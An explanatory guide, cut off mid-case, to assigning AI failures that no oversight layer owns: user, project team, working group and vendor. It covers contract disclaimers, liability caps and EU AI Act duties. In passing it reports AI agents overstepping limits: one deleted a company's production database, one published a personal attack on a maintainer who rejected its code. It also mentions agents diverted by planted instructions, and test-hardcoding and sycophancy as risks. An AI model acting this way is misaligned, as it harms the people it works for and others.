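# AI failures that no layer of oversight owns: how to find them and assign them

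## The layers of AI oversight and the failures none of them owns

Oversight of an AI system means preventing, detecting, stopping and repairing its errors. Organisations rarely leave this work to one person. They expect the employee who uses the system to notice wrong answers, the staff who run it to maintain it, a committee to approve it, and the company that sold it to have built it properly. Each party also limits what it will answer for, usually without coordinating with the others. An error can therefore fall outside every party's responsibility, even when everyone does the job they agreed to do.

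An oversight layer is a person, group or organisation that others expect to prevent, detect, stop or repair errors of an AI system. Four layers are usual where an organisation buys its AI. The user gives the system a task or acts on its output. The project team configures the system, connects it to the organisation's data and runs it. The working group is a committee or standing group that sets rules for AI use or approves systems, without running them. The vendor supplies the model, the tool built on it, or the infrastructure on which the tool acts, so several companies can share the vendor layer, as they did when a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS. Regulators and outside auditors form two further layers, at a greater distance from daily use. What each can see and change varies from place to place, but a typical division looks like this:

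| Layer | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the output and what follows from it | The wording of the task; whether to rely on the output |
| Project team | Settings, connections, logs, fault reports | Configuration, access rights, tests; whether the system stays on |
| Working group | The documents that applicants submit | Rules, conditions of approval, the list of permitted tools |
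| Vendor | Test results, known weaknesses, faults across many customers | The model or tool itself, its default settings, the terms of sale |
| Regulator | Reports, complaints, the results of its own investigations | Legal requirements and penalties |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the client and the vendor agree to show | Nothing directly; it can report a fault or withhold a favourable opinion |

The people who know of a weakness and the people who know of the use that makes it dangerous tend to work in different layers of oversight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the models fail. Some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so no supplier could have passed on a warning. *Mapping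 the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see beyond its contractual partners. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's own text, are an example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompts and can see only those it added. If the combination distorts the output, each organisation may inspect its own contribution and find nothing wrong. An outside auditor could in principle examine the whole chain, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that suppliers refuse independent auditors access, citing trade secrecy.

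Legal terms divide the layers differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes its terms from the European Union's AI Act, which defines a "provider" as one that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its authority. A firm's users, project team and working group all fall under the single term "deployer". That may be enough to decide which company a claimant should pursue, but not to determine which of the three groups inside the company was responsible for checking.

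### A missing clause

Suppose a firm gives its purchasing staff an assistant that summarises contracts. A buyer uploads a forty-page supply contract and gets a clear one-page summary. The summary leaves out a clause that renews the contract for three years unless the firm gives notice ninety days before it ends. The buyer files the summary, the notice deadline passes, and the firm owes three more years of payments.

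Every layer in this invented case can show that it did its work. The vendor had stated in its terms that outputs may contain errors and that customers must check them. The buyer trusted the assistant because it was on the firm's list of approved tools. The project team had tested whether the assistant was available when people needed it. The working group had reviewed privacy by checking where the contract text goes, how long the vendor keeps it, and who can read it. These steps were sensible, but nobody had compared summaries with contracts to see what was missing.

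The vendor's warning is a disclaimer, which is any statement by a layer, whether in a contract, a policy or a scope note, that it does not answer for a type of failure. A failure type is a class of errors that share a cause and that the same kind of check would catch. Here it is the omission of an important clause. An unowned failure is a failure type that no layer has accepted a duty to prevent, detect, stop or repair. The omission is unowned because nobody at the firm accepted the duty to check for it, even though the vendor's terms assign the checking to the customer and a court might hold the firm to them.

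These gaps arise in two ways. Sometimes every layer openly disclaims the failure, and comparing their documents reveals the gap. Sometimes each layer believes another is handling it, as the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London found among the firms that chose the cladding. Documents are a poor guide to this second kind of gap because nobody writes down a duty they think someone else holds, so finding it requires asking people what they think their colleagues are checking. In the contract case, the buyer took "approved" to mean that the working group had looked at accuracy. The working group was an assumed owner, meaning a layer that others believe covers a failure type but that has never accepted it. The case also involved an open disclaimer, from the vendor, so the gap arose in both ways.

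An unowned failure differs from one that a layer owns but misses. If the project team had agreed to compare twenty summaries a month with the original contracts but overlooked the missing renewal clause, the firm could have enlarged the sample or found a better checker. When no layer owns the failure, there is no such check to improve, and strengthening other checks, for example by running twice as many uptime tests, would not have found the missing clause.

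After its loss, the firm might declare that buyers must catch all omissions. But a buyer can find what a summary leaves out only by reading the whole contract, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. A buyer with ten minutes for each contract would be a nominal owner, a layer that is assigned a failure type on paper but lacks the information, authority or time to deal with it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) includes a narrower version, "nominal responsibility" without authority, among 20 conditions drawn from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Only six passages concern this condition, three in the papers and three in the interviews, so the condition is documented, but we don't know how common it is.

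### Acting, answering and paying

People use "responsible" for several different duties, and an organisation can assign one without assigning another. From here on, responsibility means a duty to act, for example by running a check, stopping the system or repairing the damage. Accountability means a duty to answer for one's conduct, and liability means a duty to pay. Cooper and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which might be a board, a regulator or the people harmed, can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences.

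In the contract case, the firm pays its supplier and the head of purchasing explains the loss to the board. Next month's summaries still go unchecked, because paying for and explaining one loss do not create a duty to check before the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of the difference from maritime law, in which a court can seize a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owners stay away. The claimant is paid even though no owner has come forward to answer for anything.

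Liability can still create responsibility indirectly. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a party pays without anyone having to prove fault, for a range of harms that many parties produce together. They favour it because it moves the cost from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, who then have a motive to take care. But a motive is weaker than a duty, and a vendor may find it cheaper to pay for a few missed clauses than to test for them.

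### Many hands and the four barriers

Dennis Thompson described a version of this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* in 1980 and called it the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The customary answers were to blame the person at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual had helped cause the outcome and had acted knowingly and without compulsion.

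Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects two excuses that officials give. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone else involved could say the same, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance fails when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the particular mistake was a surprise. Layered oversight produces an excuse similar to the first, "someone else was going to check", which fails for the same reason, since if it clears the buyer, it also clears the working group.

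Thompson admits that this method has limits, because the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. He therefore proposes naming particular people who must monitor the organisation's structure and correct it or recommend corrections. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and close knowledge of the organisation, which conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from long association with colleagues. Thompson concedes the irony that his remedy for too many hands is to add more, with more precise duties. It is the right kind of remedy for an unowned failure because it assigns a duty before the failure happens, but an overseer whom nobody has to listen to would own the failure only in name.

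The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which describes four barriers to accountability. The first is many hands, where separate groups write separate modules, rely on other people's software and run it on other people's hardware. The second is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, although a machine cannot bear blame. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which companies assert strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to deny liability for what it does.

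Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, found all four still present in machine learning, and two of them harder to argue with. They imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its developers can excuse a missed tumour by saying that the system is performing within its stated error rate. If critics reject that answer for an individual patient, the developers can call the miss a bug. The vendor in the contract case can make the same two excuses. It can also claim that the customer misused the product, an excuse Cooper and colleagues call the human user as scapegoat.

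These barriers explain why nobody answers for a harm after it happens. A failure is unowned when nobody had a duty to act beforehand, and either problem can occur without the other. When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who caused an accident even if every check had an owner, and a failure can go unowned when only two people are involved. Disclaimers contribute to both problems, because the same sentence that shields a vendor from blame also leads the vendor's staff to think the check is not their job.

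Nguyen and colleagues go further than Nissenbaum, arguing that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, unless the arrangement itself changes. They test this on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, whose licence disclaims liability all along the chain. After a volunteer maintainer of a programming library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set it running. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions. The case shows that a search for the owner of a failure may find no one to ask. But the researchers used three public sources on a single case, chosen as an illustration, so the count is not evidence of how often accountability is impossible.

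### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a problem that is easily mistaken for an unowned failure. It starts from the familiar rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences of using a machine as long as it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If a burning candle sets fire to a house, we blame the person who lit it, and if the candle explodes, we blame the maker. The rule is based on control, which the manufacturer hands to the operator by specifying what the machine will do, so that the operator can predict it.

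Machines that learn while in use can cause harm for which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can justly be held responsible. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay causes a large financial loss. No operator chose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had altered its own parameters after installation. Better programming could not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The responsibility gap is the set of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be justly held responsible for.

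An unowned failure comes from how people have divided their duties, and even an ordinary spreadsheet with no learning in it can produce one. But Matthias's gap comes from unpredictability, and it would remain even if someone held every duty. If the building appointed a lift supervisor, on his argument it would still be unjust to blame the supervisor for that half hour.

For Thompson, a mistake is foreseeable enough if mistakes of that kind were probable. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge is not enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against the error that actually happens. He may be right about blame for a single event, but his argument is much weaker when applied to assigning checks. The firm can know that some summaries will omit a clause, and give somebody the job of looking for omissions, without knowing which summaries will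 have them. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without properly warning of its dangers.

The argument has since moved from lifts to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) holds that neither the developer nor the user who prompted an agent can predict what it will do, because errors or instructions planted by a third party may divert it from its task. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reply in effect that calling a system autonomous hides the human choices behind it. When an agent deletes a live system, people had already set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Each of those choices can carry a duty to check, even if the deletion was a surprise.

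*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the philosophers into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, and deflationists, who expect existing institutions to absorb it. An organisation doesn't have to wait for them to agree before assigning checks for the failures it can already describe. But it cannot name an owner in advance for a kind of failure nobody has thought of, and there the practical problem overlaps with the philosophical one.

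## Collecting what each layer says it does not cover

To find out whether a failure type is unowned, someone first has to collect the stated limits of each oversight layer. This works best for one system in one use at a time. Purchasing staff and customer service staff may use the same assistant under different settings, and an error that nobody checks for in one department may have an owner in the other. Whoever collects the limits should also name the people and companies in each layer, because "the vendor" may turn out to be a reseller, a model developer and a cloud provider, each with its own terms.

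| Layer | Documents to gather | What to extract |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Order form, main agreement, product-specific terms, usage policy, documentation, risk reports | Clauses on accuracy, agents, test features and forbidden uses; promises to pay; liability caps; scope notes |
| Project team | Acceptance criteria, test results, support agreement, monitoring plan | Which properties the team tested; which faults it will repair, and how soon |
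| Working group | Terms of reference, application form, minutes, letters of approval | Which questions it asks; which it leaves to others; what its approval means |
| User | AI policy, training material, on-screen warnings | What users must check, by what method and before which decisions |

The description of what the client asked an outside auditor to examine shows what the audit covers. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI gives business customers, on request, an independent auditor's report on its security policies, procedures and controls. That report is useful evidence about security, but not about whether a summary of a contract is complete.

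### How to record a limit

Each limit gets its own row in a record, with its exact wording, the date, the type of failure it excludes, the party that is supposed to handle that failure instead, and whether that party has agreed to.

The exact wording matters because paraphrases tend to drop small words that change the meaning. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, OpenAI may review apps that connect ChatGPT to other companies' software but has no obligation to do so. Summarizing this as "OpenAI reviews apps" would wrongly present an optional review as a duty.

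Each record should include the document's version and the date someone read it. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates OpenAI's clause on AI agents to 30 September 2026 and a new exclusion for a voice feature to 17 October. OpenAI updated the same document again on 13 November. A firm that copied the terms in August would have no record of the agent clause. Not every change matters. One that ConductAtlas logged in May 2026 only removed a phrase from the header of OpenAI's business terms.

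A failure type should usually be narrower than the exclusion it comes from. A vendor's warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" covers both contract clauses that the assistant invents and ones it leaves out. Searching the contract for each clause in the output exposes the invented ones but not the omitted ones. The two failures therefore need separate rows, even though the vendor excluded both in one sentence.

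The acceptance entry takes the most work. Signing a vendor's terms binds the firm but does not give any particular buyer the job of comparing summaries with contracts. The record should say "accepted" only where a named person or team has agreed to do that check. Where there is only a signed contract, "firm bound, nobody named" is more accurate.

### What vendors exclude

Vendors often state their limits across several documents. OpenAI's Service Terms override its main agreement where the two conflict, so someone who reads only the main agreement can miss the clause that applies.

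Both vendors leave it to the user to check outputs for accuracy. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for using outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. The version OpenAI offers US government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft has a longer clause on the use of customer data but the same clause on accuracy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell individual users not to rely on any output without independently confirming its accuracy.

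Anthropic's terms for schools also require the school to pass the warning on, by notifying its users that they should not rely on factual claims without checking them. The school must also decide where human review is appropriate. The job of checking therefore moves from the vendor to the school, and then to a teacher or pupil. But the clause only requires the school to notify these users, who may not have agreed to check anything.

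The same approach now extends to agents. OpenAI's customers are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That oversight includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions, but OpenAI leaves customers to work out how much review is appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions", such as operating software or processing data. A vendor can also exclude a failure by forbidding the use in which it would occur. In October 2026 Google extended its restrictions on high-risk activities to AI agents by name, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. If a customer ignores such a restriction, the vendor will say it never agreed to support that use.

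Clauses about money can be mistaken for promises of quality. An indemnity, for example, is a promise to bear the cost of a claim that someone else brings. OpenAI's output indemnity covers claims that an output infringes a third party's intellectual property. Exceptions include cases where the customer modified the output, combined it with another company's product or ignored a safety feature. The indemnity would not help the firm whose assistant left out the renewal clause, because the firm suffered its own loss and nobody accused it of infringement.

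A liability cap limits what the vendor pays even if it is at fault. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps most other losses at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The 2026 version keeps the twelve-month limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Suppose the firm pays $30,000 a year for its assistant and the unwanted renewal costs it $900,000. Even if it proved OpenAI was at fault and the whole loss was direct, it would normally recover no more than $30,000. For individual users, Anthropic caps liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. Whether courts uphold such limits is a legal question, so the record should state only what the vendor wrote.

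The duties that vendors accept also belong in the record. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation and that it will follow its stated security measures. The documentation is therefore worth reading closely, because it defines what the vendor has promised to deliver. The exception is features still in testing, which OpenAI offers without any warranty or indemnity.

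Searching for the word "responsible" will miss some exclusions. The research project Loyal Agents sorts vendors' terms into classes, including express disclaimers and implicit allocations of risk. Its example of an implicit allocation is Google's general terms of May 2024, which cover the consumer version of Gemini. Google offers the service "as is", makes users responsible for their accounts and caps its liability at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. These clauses leave the user with most of the cost of an error, although none names a particular error.

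If the firm in the contract case had used OpenAI's models, part of its record might have looked like this. The wording in the last three rows is invented.

| Exact wording | Document and version | Failure type | Handed to | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output" | OpenAI Services Agreement, May 2025; newer version in force since 1 January 2026, to be reread | Summary omits an important clause | Customer | Firm bound, nobody named |
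| "You are responsible for actions they take" | OpenAI Service terms, 13 November 2026 | Agent sends a notice to the wrong supplier | Customer | Firm bound, nobody named |
| "The assistant must be available during working hours" | Project team's acceptance criteria, March 2026 | Summary omits an important clause | Not mentioned | Ask the project team |
| "The group reviews data protection" | Working group's terms of reference, January 2026 | Summary omits an important clause | Not mentioned | Ask the working group |
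| "Staff must check AI output before relying on it" | Firm's AI policy, February 2026 | Summary omits an important clause | Buyer | Buyers received the policy; none has confirmed |

### Scope notes in risk reports

AI developers also publish reports on the dangers of their models, each with a defined scope. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not negligible for its model Claude Opus 4.

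The introduction limits that conclusion. Anthropic left out harm in which people's own bad intentions play a central part, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem). The report also covers Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Its analysis of specific dangers focuses on models used inside Anthropic or a major government. A software firm that bought Sonnet 4.5 therefore could not apply the "very low" finding to its own model or to the risk of test-hardcoding.

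A scope note is weaker evidence of a gap than a clause in a contract. Anthropic left sycophancy out of one analysis, but people at the company may still work on it. The right entry is "not covered in this report", and the next step is to look for another document that might cover it, such as a system card, which describes a developer's tests of a particular model.

### Policies that leave the checking to the user

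The shortest policy an organisation can adopt is to make users check everything. The German research community that studies the universe and matter (ErUM) discussed responsibility for AI at a 2025 workshop in Aachen. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger et al., 2025) reports that the discussions concluded that the user "is and stays responsible" for checking what a prompt produces. In joint work, people share accountability for the result, and each person remains responsible for their own contribution.

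If one of five authors on a joint paper uses AI to write the analysis code, that author must check it, and all five answer for the paper. The other four may reasonably believe that the code already has an owner. Whether any of them must look at the code depends on what the group agreed, so the record needs an entry for this question. The workshop report is more definite about industry, where responsibility can lie with a designated person who can verify the algorithms, such as a product owner.

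In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, a guide for astronomers, Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) describe checking AI output as invisible labour. Someone has to find each false citation and faulty line of code, and they warn that this unrewarded work may fall disproportionately on junior researchers and women. They suggest a rule that whoever deploys an AI tool must verify its output and may not delegate the task. The rule would stop a professor from generating a draft and leaving a student to find the mistakes.

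In a company, though, "whoever deploys" could mean the project team that installed the assistant or the buyer who used it that morning. Someone has to ask the policy's author which layer they meant. Ntampaka and colleagues also say that high-consequence uses may need formal evaluation or carefully curated test samples, which an individual user is unlikely to prepare alone.

Both documents improve on the vendors' terms by pointing to a person and not merely to an organisation. Only a test can show whether that person has the time and knowledge to find the errors, but the record at this stage can include whether the policy gives a method. A buyer told only to "check the output" does not know whether to reread the whole contract or just look up the dates in the summary.

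### Project teams, working groups and whom companies blame

A project team's limits are often harder to find because nobody wrote them as limits. The reader has to infer them from the acceptance criteria, the conditions that a system must meet before the team puts it into service. If all the criteria concern speed, availability and access rights, the team has not agreed to test accuracy, even if it never said so. For a working group, the best evidence is often the application form. A form with twelve questions about personal data and none about errors suggests that the group's approval covers privacy but not accuracy.

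People who build AI may also treat a problem as outside their job without writing that down. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, and they thought some of the work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. The interviews are now several years old, and 27 people are too few to show how common this attitude is.

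Surveys from 2026 suggest that senior managers would give conflicting answers. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) describes a survey of 108 executives and board members by the advisory firm Pearl Meyer. Of the board members, 90% said the company's most senior executives were responsible for leading AI. Of the executives, 32% named the senior executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top and 17% the heads of functions such as finance. In a later Pearl Meyer survey, reported in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026), only 34% of senior executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI.

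*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that between 15% and 19% of security chiefs said no single executive was accountable for AI governance, with little difference between small and large companies. Where there was an owner, the job title varied with company size. It was most often the security chief in companies with revenue under $1 billion (26%), the chief information officer in those between $1 billion and $10 billion (38%), and a head of AI in those with $10 billion or more (22%). The last figure represents about 16 of only 73 respondents. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 20% of respondents to a poll by the professional association ISACA did not know who would be ultimately responsible, and more than half did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security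 incident.

Other surveys found that the people held accountable for AI systems often do not fully control them. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52% of technology leaders hold the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when someone else controls the agents. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) describes an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control. Some of these officers may be owners in name only.

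None of these surveys measures unowned failures. Their questions cover who is accountable for AI or makes decisions about it, and people at a company can agree on that while nobody reads the contracts. Some of the sponsors sell advice or software to the people they survey. Still, if executives disagree about who is in charge, their staff may not agree about who checks for a missing clause.

A reviewer can ask each layer separately a narrow question, such as "If a summary left out a renewal clause, who would notice?" If the buyers name the working group and the working group names the buyers, each is an assumed owner. How people describe the system also belongs in the file, including any organisation chart that lists an AI agent as a member of staff. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as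 an employee, managers identified 18% fewer errors, and the accountability they assigned to individuals fell by nine percentage points.

### Misreading silence and marketing

If a layer doesn't say whether it covers a failure, the record should list that failure as "not mentioned" until someone from the layer answers the question. The most common temptation is to assume that the layer covers it, as the buyer in the contract case did after reading the word "approved". Assuming that it doesn't is also a mistake, since the working group, for example, may test accuracy out of habit. If it does, answering the question may lead it to accept the duty formally.

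Marketing can also lead a hurried reader to overestimate what a vendor covers. On a promotional page, Google Cloud tells customers that Google will indemnify them against third parties' intellectual property claims over content from "a range of our products", provided they follow responsible AI practices. The promise is limited to intellectual property, and a separate Google Cloud list sets out which services it covers. For models that developers reach through Google's Vertex AI interface, the list includes only generally available versions, so a team that builds on a preview model should not assume it is protected. The collector should enter a vendor as the owner of a failure type only on the basis of a document that binds the vendor.

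A vendor may still do work that it disclaims. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not guarantee that the company will correct defects, though the company may correct many of them. The entry should be "No duty accepted", because a customer may benefit from such repairs but cannot rely on them.

### The case for disclaimers

Vendors have good reasons to limit what they answer for. The main one is that they cannot see every use, as Reed and colleagues also point out. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government agency report that drew on public comments, accepts much of this argument. Nobody can identify all risks before a system goes into use, customers may alter a model, making it safer or more dangerous, and its effects depend on where and how they use it.

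Price is another reason to limit liability, since a company that charges a small monthly fee cannot easily promise to cover a loss of any size. If it had to, it might raise the price or withdraw the product. Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on liability.

The NTIA report also gives the opposing argument, that developers make critical decisions early, have privileged knowledge of their systems and may be best placed to manage certain risks. The two arguments apply to different failures. Only the customer can know whether ninety days' notice matters to its business, but the vendor can test how often its model leaves clauses out of long contracts, and may learn of the same fault from many customers. A general warning about accuracy covers both kinds of failure, so it is a poor guide to who should handle each.

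A more specific disclaimer can help. OpenAI tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to use it to analyse medical images or heart traces, so a hospital knows which uses to block and can assign someone to block them. If a warning is general, the customer has to ask what the vendor has tested, on what kind of document and with what error rate. The NTIA report recommends that developers and customers exchange this sort of information. If the vendor has no figures or declines to share them, the customer records its reply and the date.

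## Finding out what the law assigns in spite of disclaimers

A vendor and its customer can agree on who bears a loss, but their contract does not cancel the duties that a statute places on either of them. It also does not bind people who never signed it, such as a passenger who gets wrong information from an airline's chatbot. For each failure type, the record of stated limits should therefore also list any legal duty, who holds it, which uses it covers and when it starts. Sometimes this entry identifies an owner for a failure that every document disclaims. More often, the law makes a company responsible and leaves it to decide who does the checking.

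### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between a system's provider and the deployer that uses it, and the heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, which must fall within one of eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

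The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the regulator and the provider or distributor.

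Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This rule is aimed at nominal owners. It would be hard to argue that a recruiter with ten seconds for each applicant has the necessary support, regardless of the company's AI policy. But the deployer can still organise its own staff, so the Act does not settle whether the recruiters or the project team do the work. The deployer also monitors according to the provider's instructions, so a failure type that the instructions omit may still have no one checking for it. Reed and colleagues read most of these provisions as duties of care, under which the deployer guarantees that monitoring exists but not that it will prevent harm. They treat the duty to suspend as absolute.

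None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A type of system that was lawfully on the market before its start date can stay on sale after that date without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

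The contract assistant would fall outside the high-risk rules, because summarising supply contracts is not among the uses in Annex III. A European firm would still have a duty to support its staff's "AI literacy", their ability to use AI while understanding its risks. The July amendment softened that duty, and the firm does not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The firm might have to teach buyers that summaries can omit clauses, but the Act does not require anyone to look for the omissions.

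### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company that starts as a deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system or its use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, lists three ways this happens. The second and third examples below come from Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE.

| What the company does | Example |
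|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | An agency sells a vendor's applicant-screening tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | A retailer adds staff performance data to a tool for ranking job applicants and uses it to decide promotions |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A company builds a tool on a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants by their CVs |

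In the first case, the two companies may divide the obligations differently by contract. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the system was assessed for. A project team could make such a change in an afternoon without realising it had made its employer a provider.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The last item matters most for unowned failures, because the company that knows how people will use the system also learns of its weaknesses.

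The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy can therefore leave a customer with the full duties of a provider and no right, under this paragraph, to learn how the system fails. Schnurr notes that a separate paragraph, which has no such exception, requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will give. It is unclear which paragraph prevails, and the July amendment did not settle this. Whoever keeps the record should check the vendor's documents for such a ban and compare it with what the staff actually do.

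### Gaps when everyone complies

Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly using the third system's output. The first vendor then releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something different from those the ward alarm's vendor tested it on, so the alarm may miss patients who are getting worse.

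No vendor has broken a rule or changed the alarm. The hospital must monitor each system, but the alarm's instructions may not cover updates to another company's product. Assessing each system separately will not reveal that an upstream update has made a downstream threshold wrong, so somebody has to accept responsibility for that type of failure by name.

A change of use can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and later some of them start using it to compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear when such use would make the company the provider of a high-risk system. An agent might also begin work in a high-risk area while pursuing a broader task, although nobody deployed it to work in that area.

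The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so a provider that discovers a dangerous fault may not know which customers to warn. It is also unclear whether providers must watch for modifications themselves. For general-purpose models, the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure that a customer's changes comply if they are too small to create a new model in law. The model's documentation may then go out of date with no one obliged to correct it.

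Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. That would help with gradual change in one system, but less with the hospital case, where a single update caused the problem and the harm appeared in another vendor's product.

### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective products, even if they cannot prove that the manufacturer was careless. It cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from something within its control, such as a software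 update.

A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers partly offset the advantage vendors have in knowing more about their systems than claimants do.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. If a defective medical AI injures a patient, its manufacturer may have to pay even if the hospital's contract disclaims all liability. The firm that missed its renewal deadline cannot claim under the directive, because it is a company and lost only money.

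### Blaming the machine

Some defendants have tried to shift responsibility to the AI system itself. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the airline's chatbot suggested that a passenger could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed C$880 for the difference in price.

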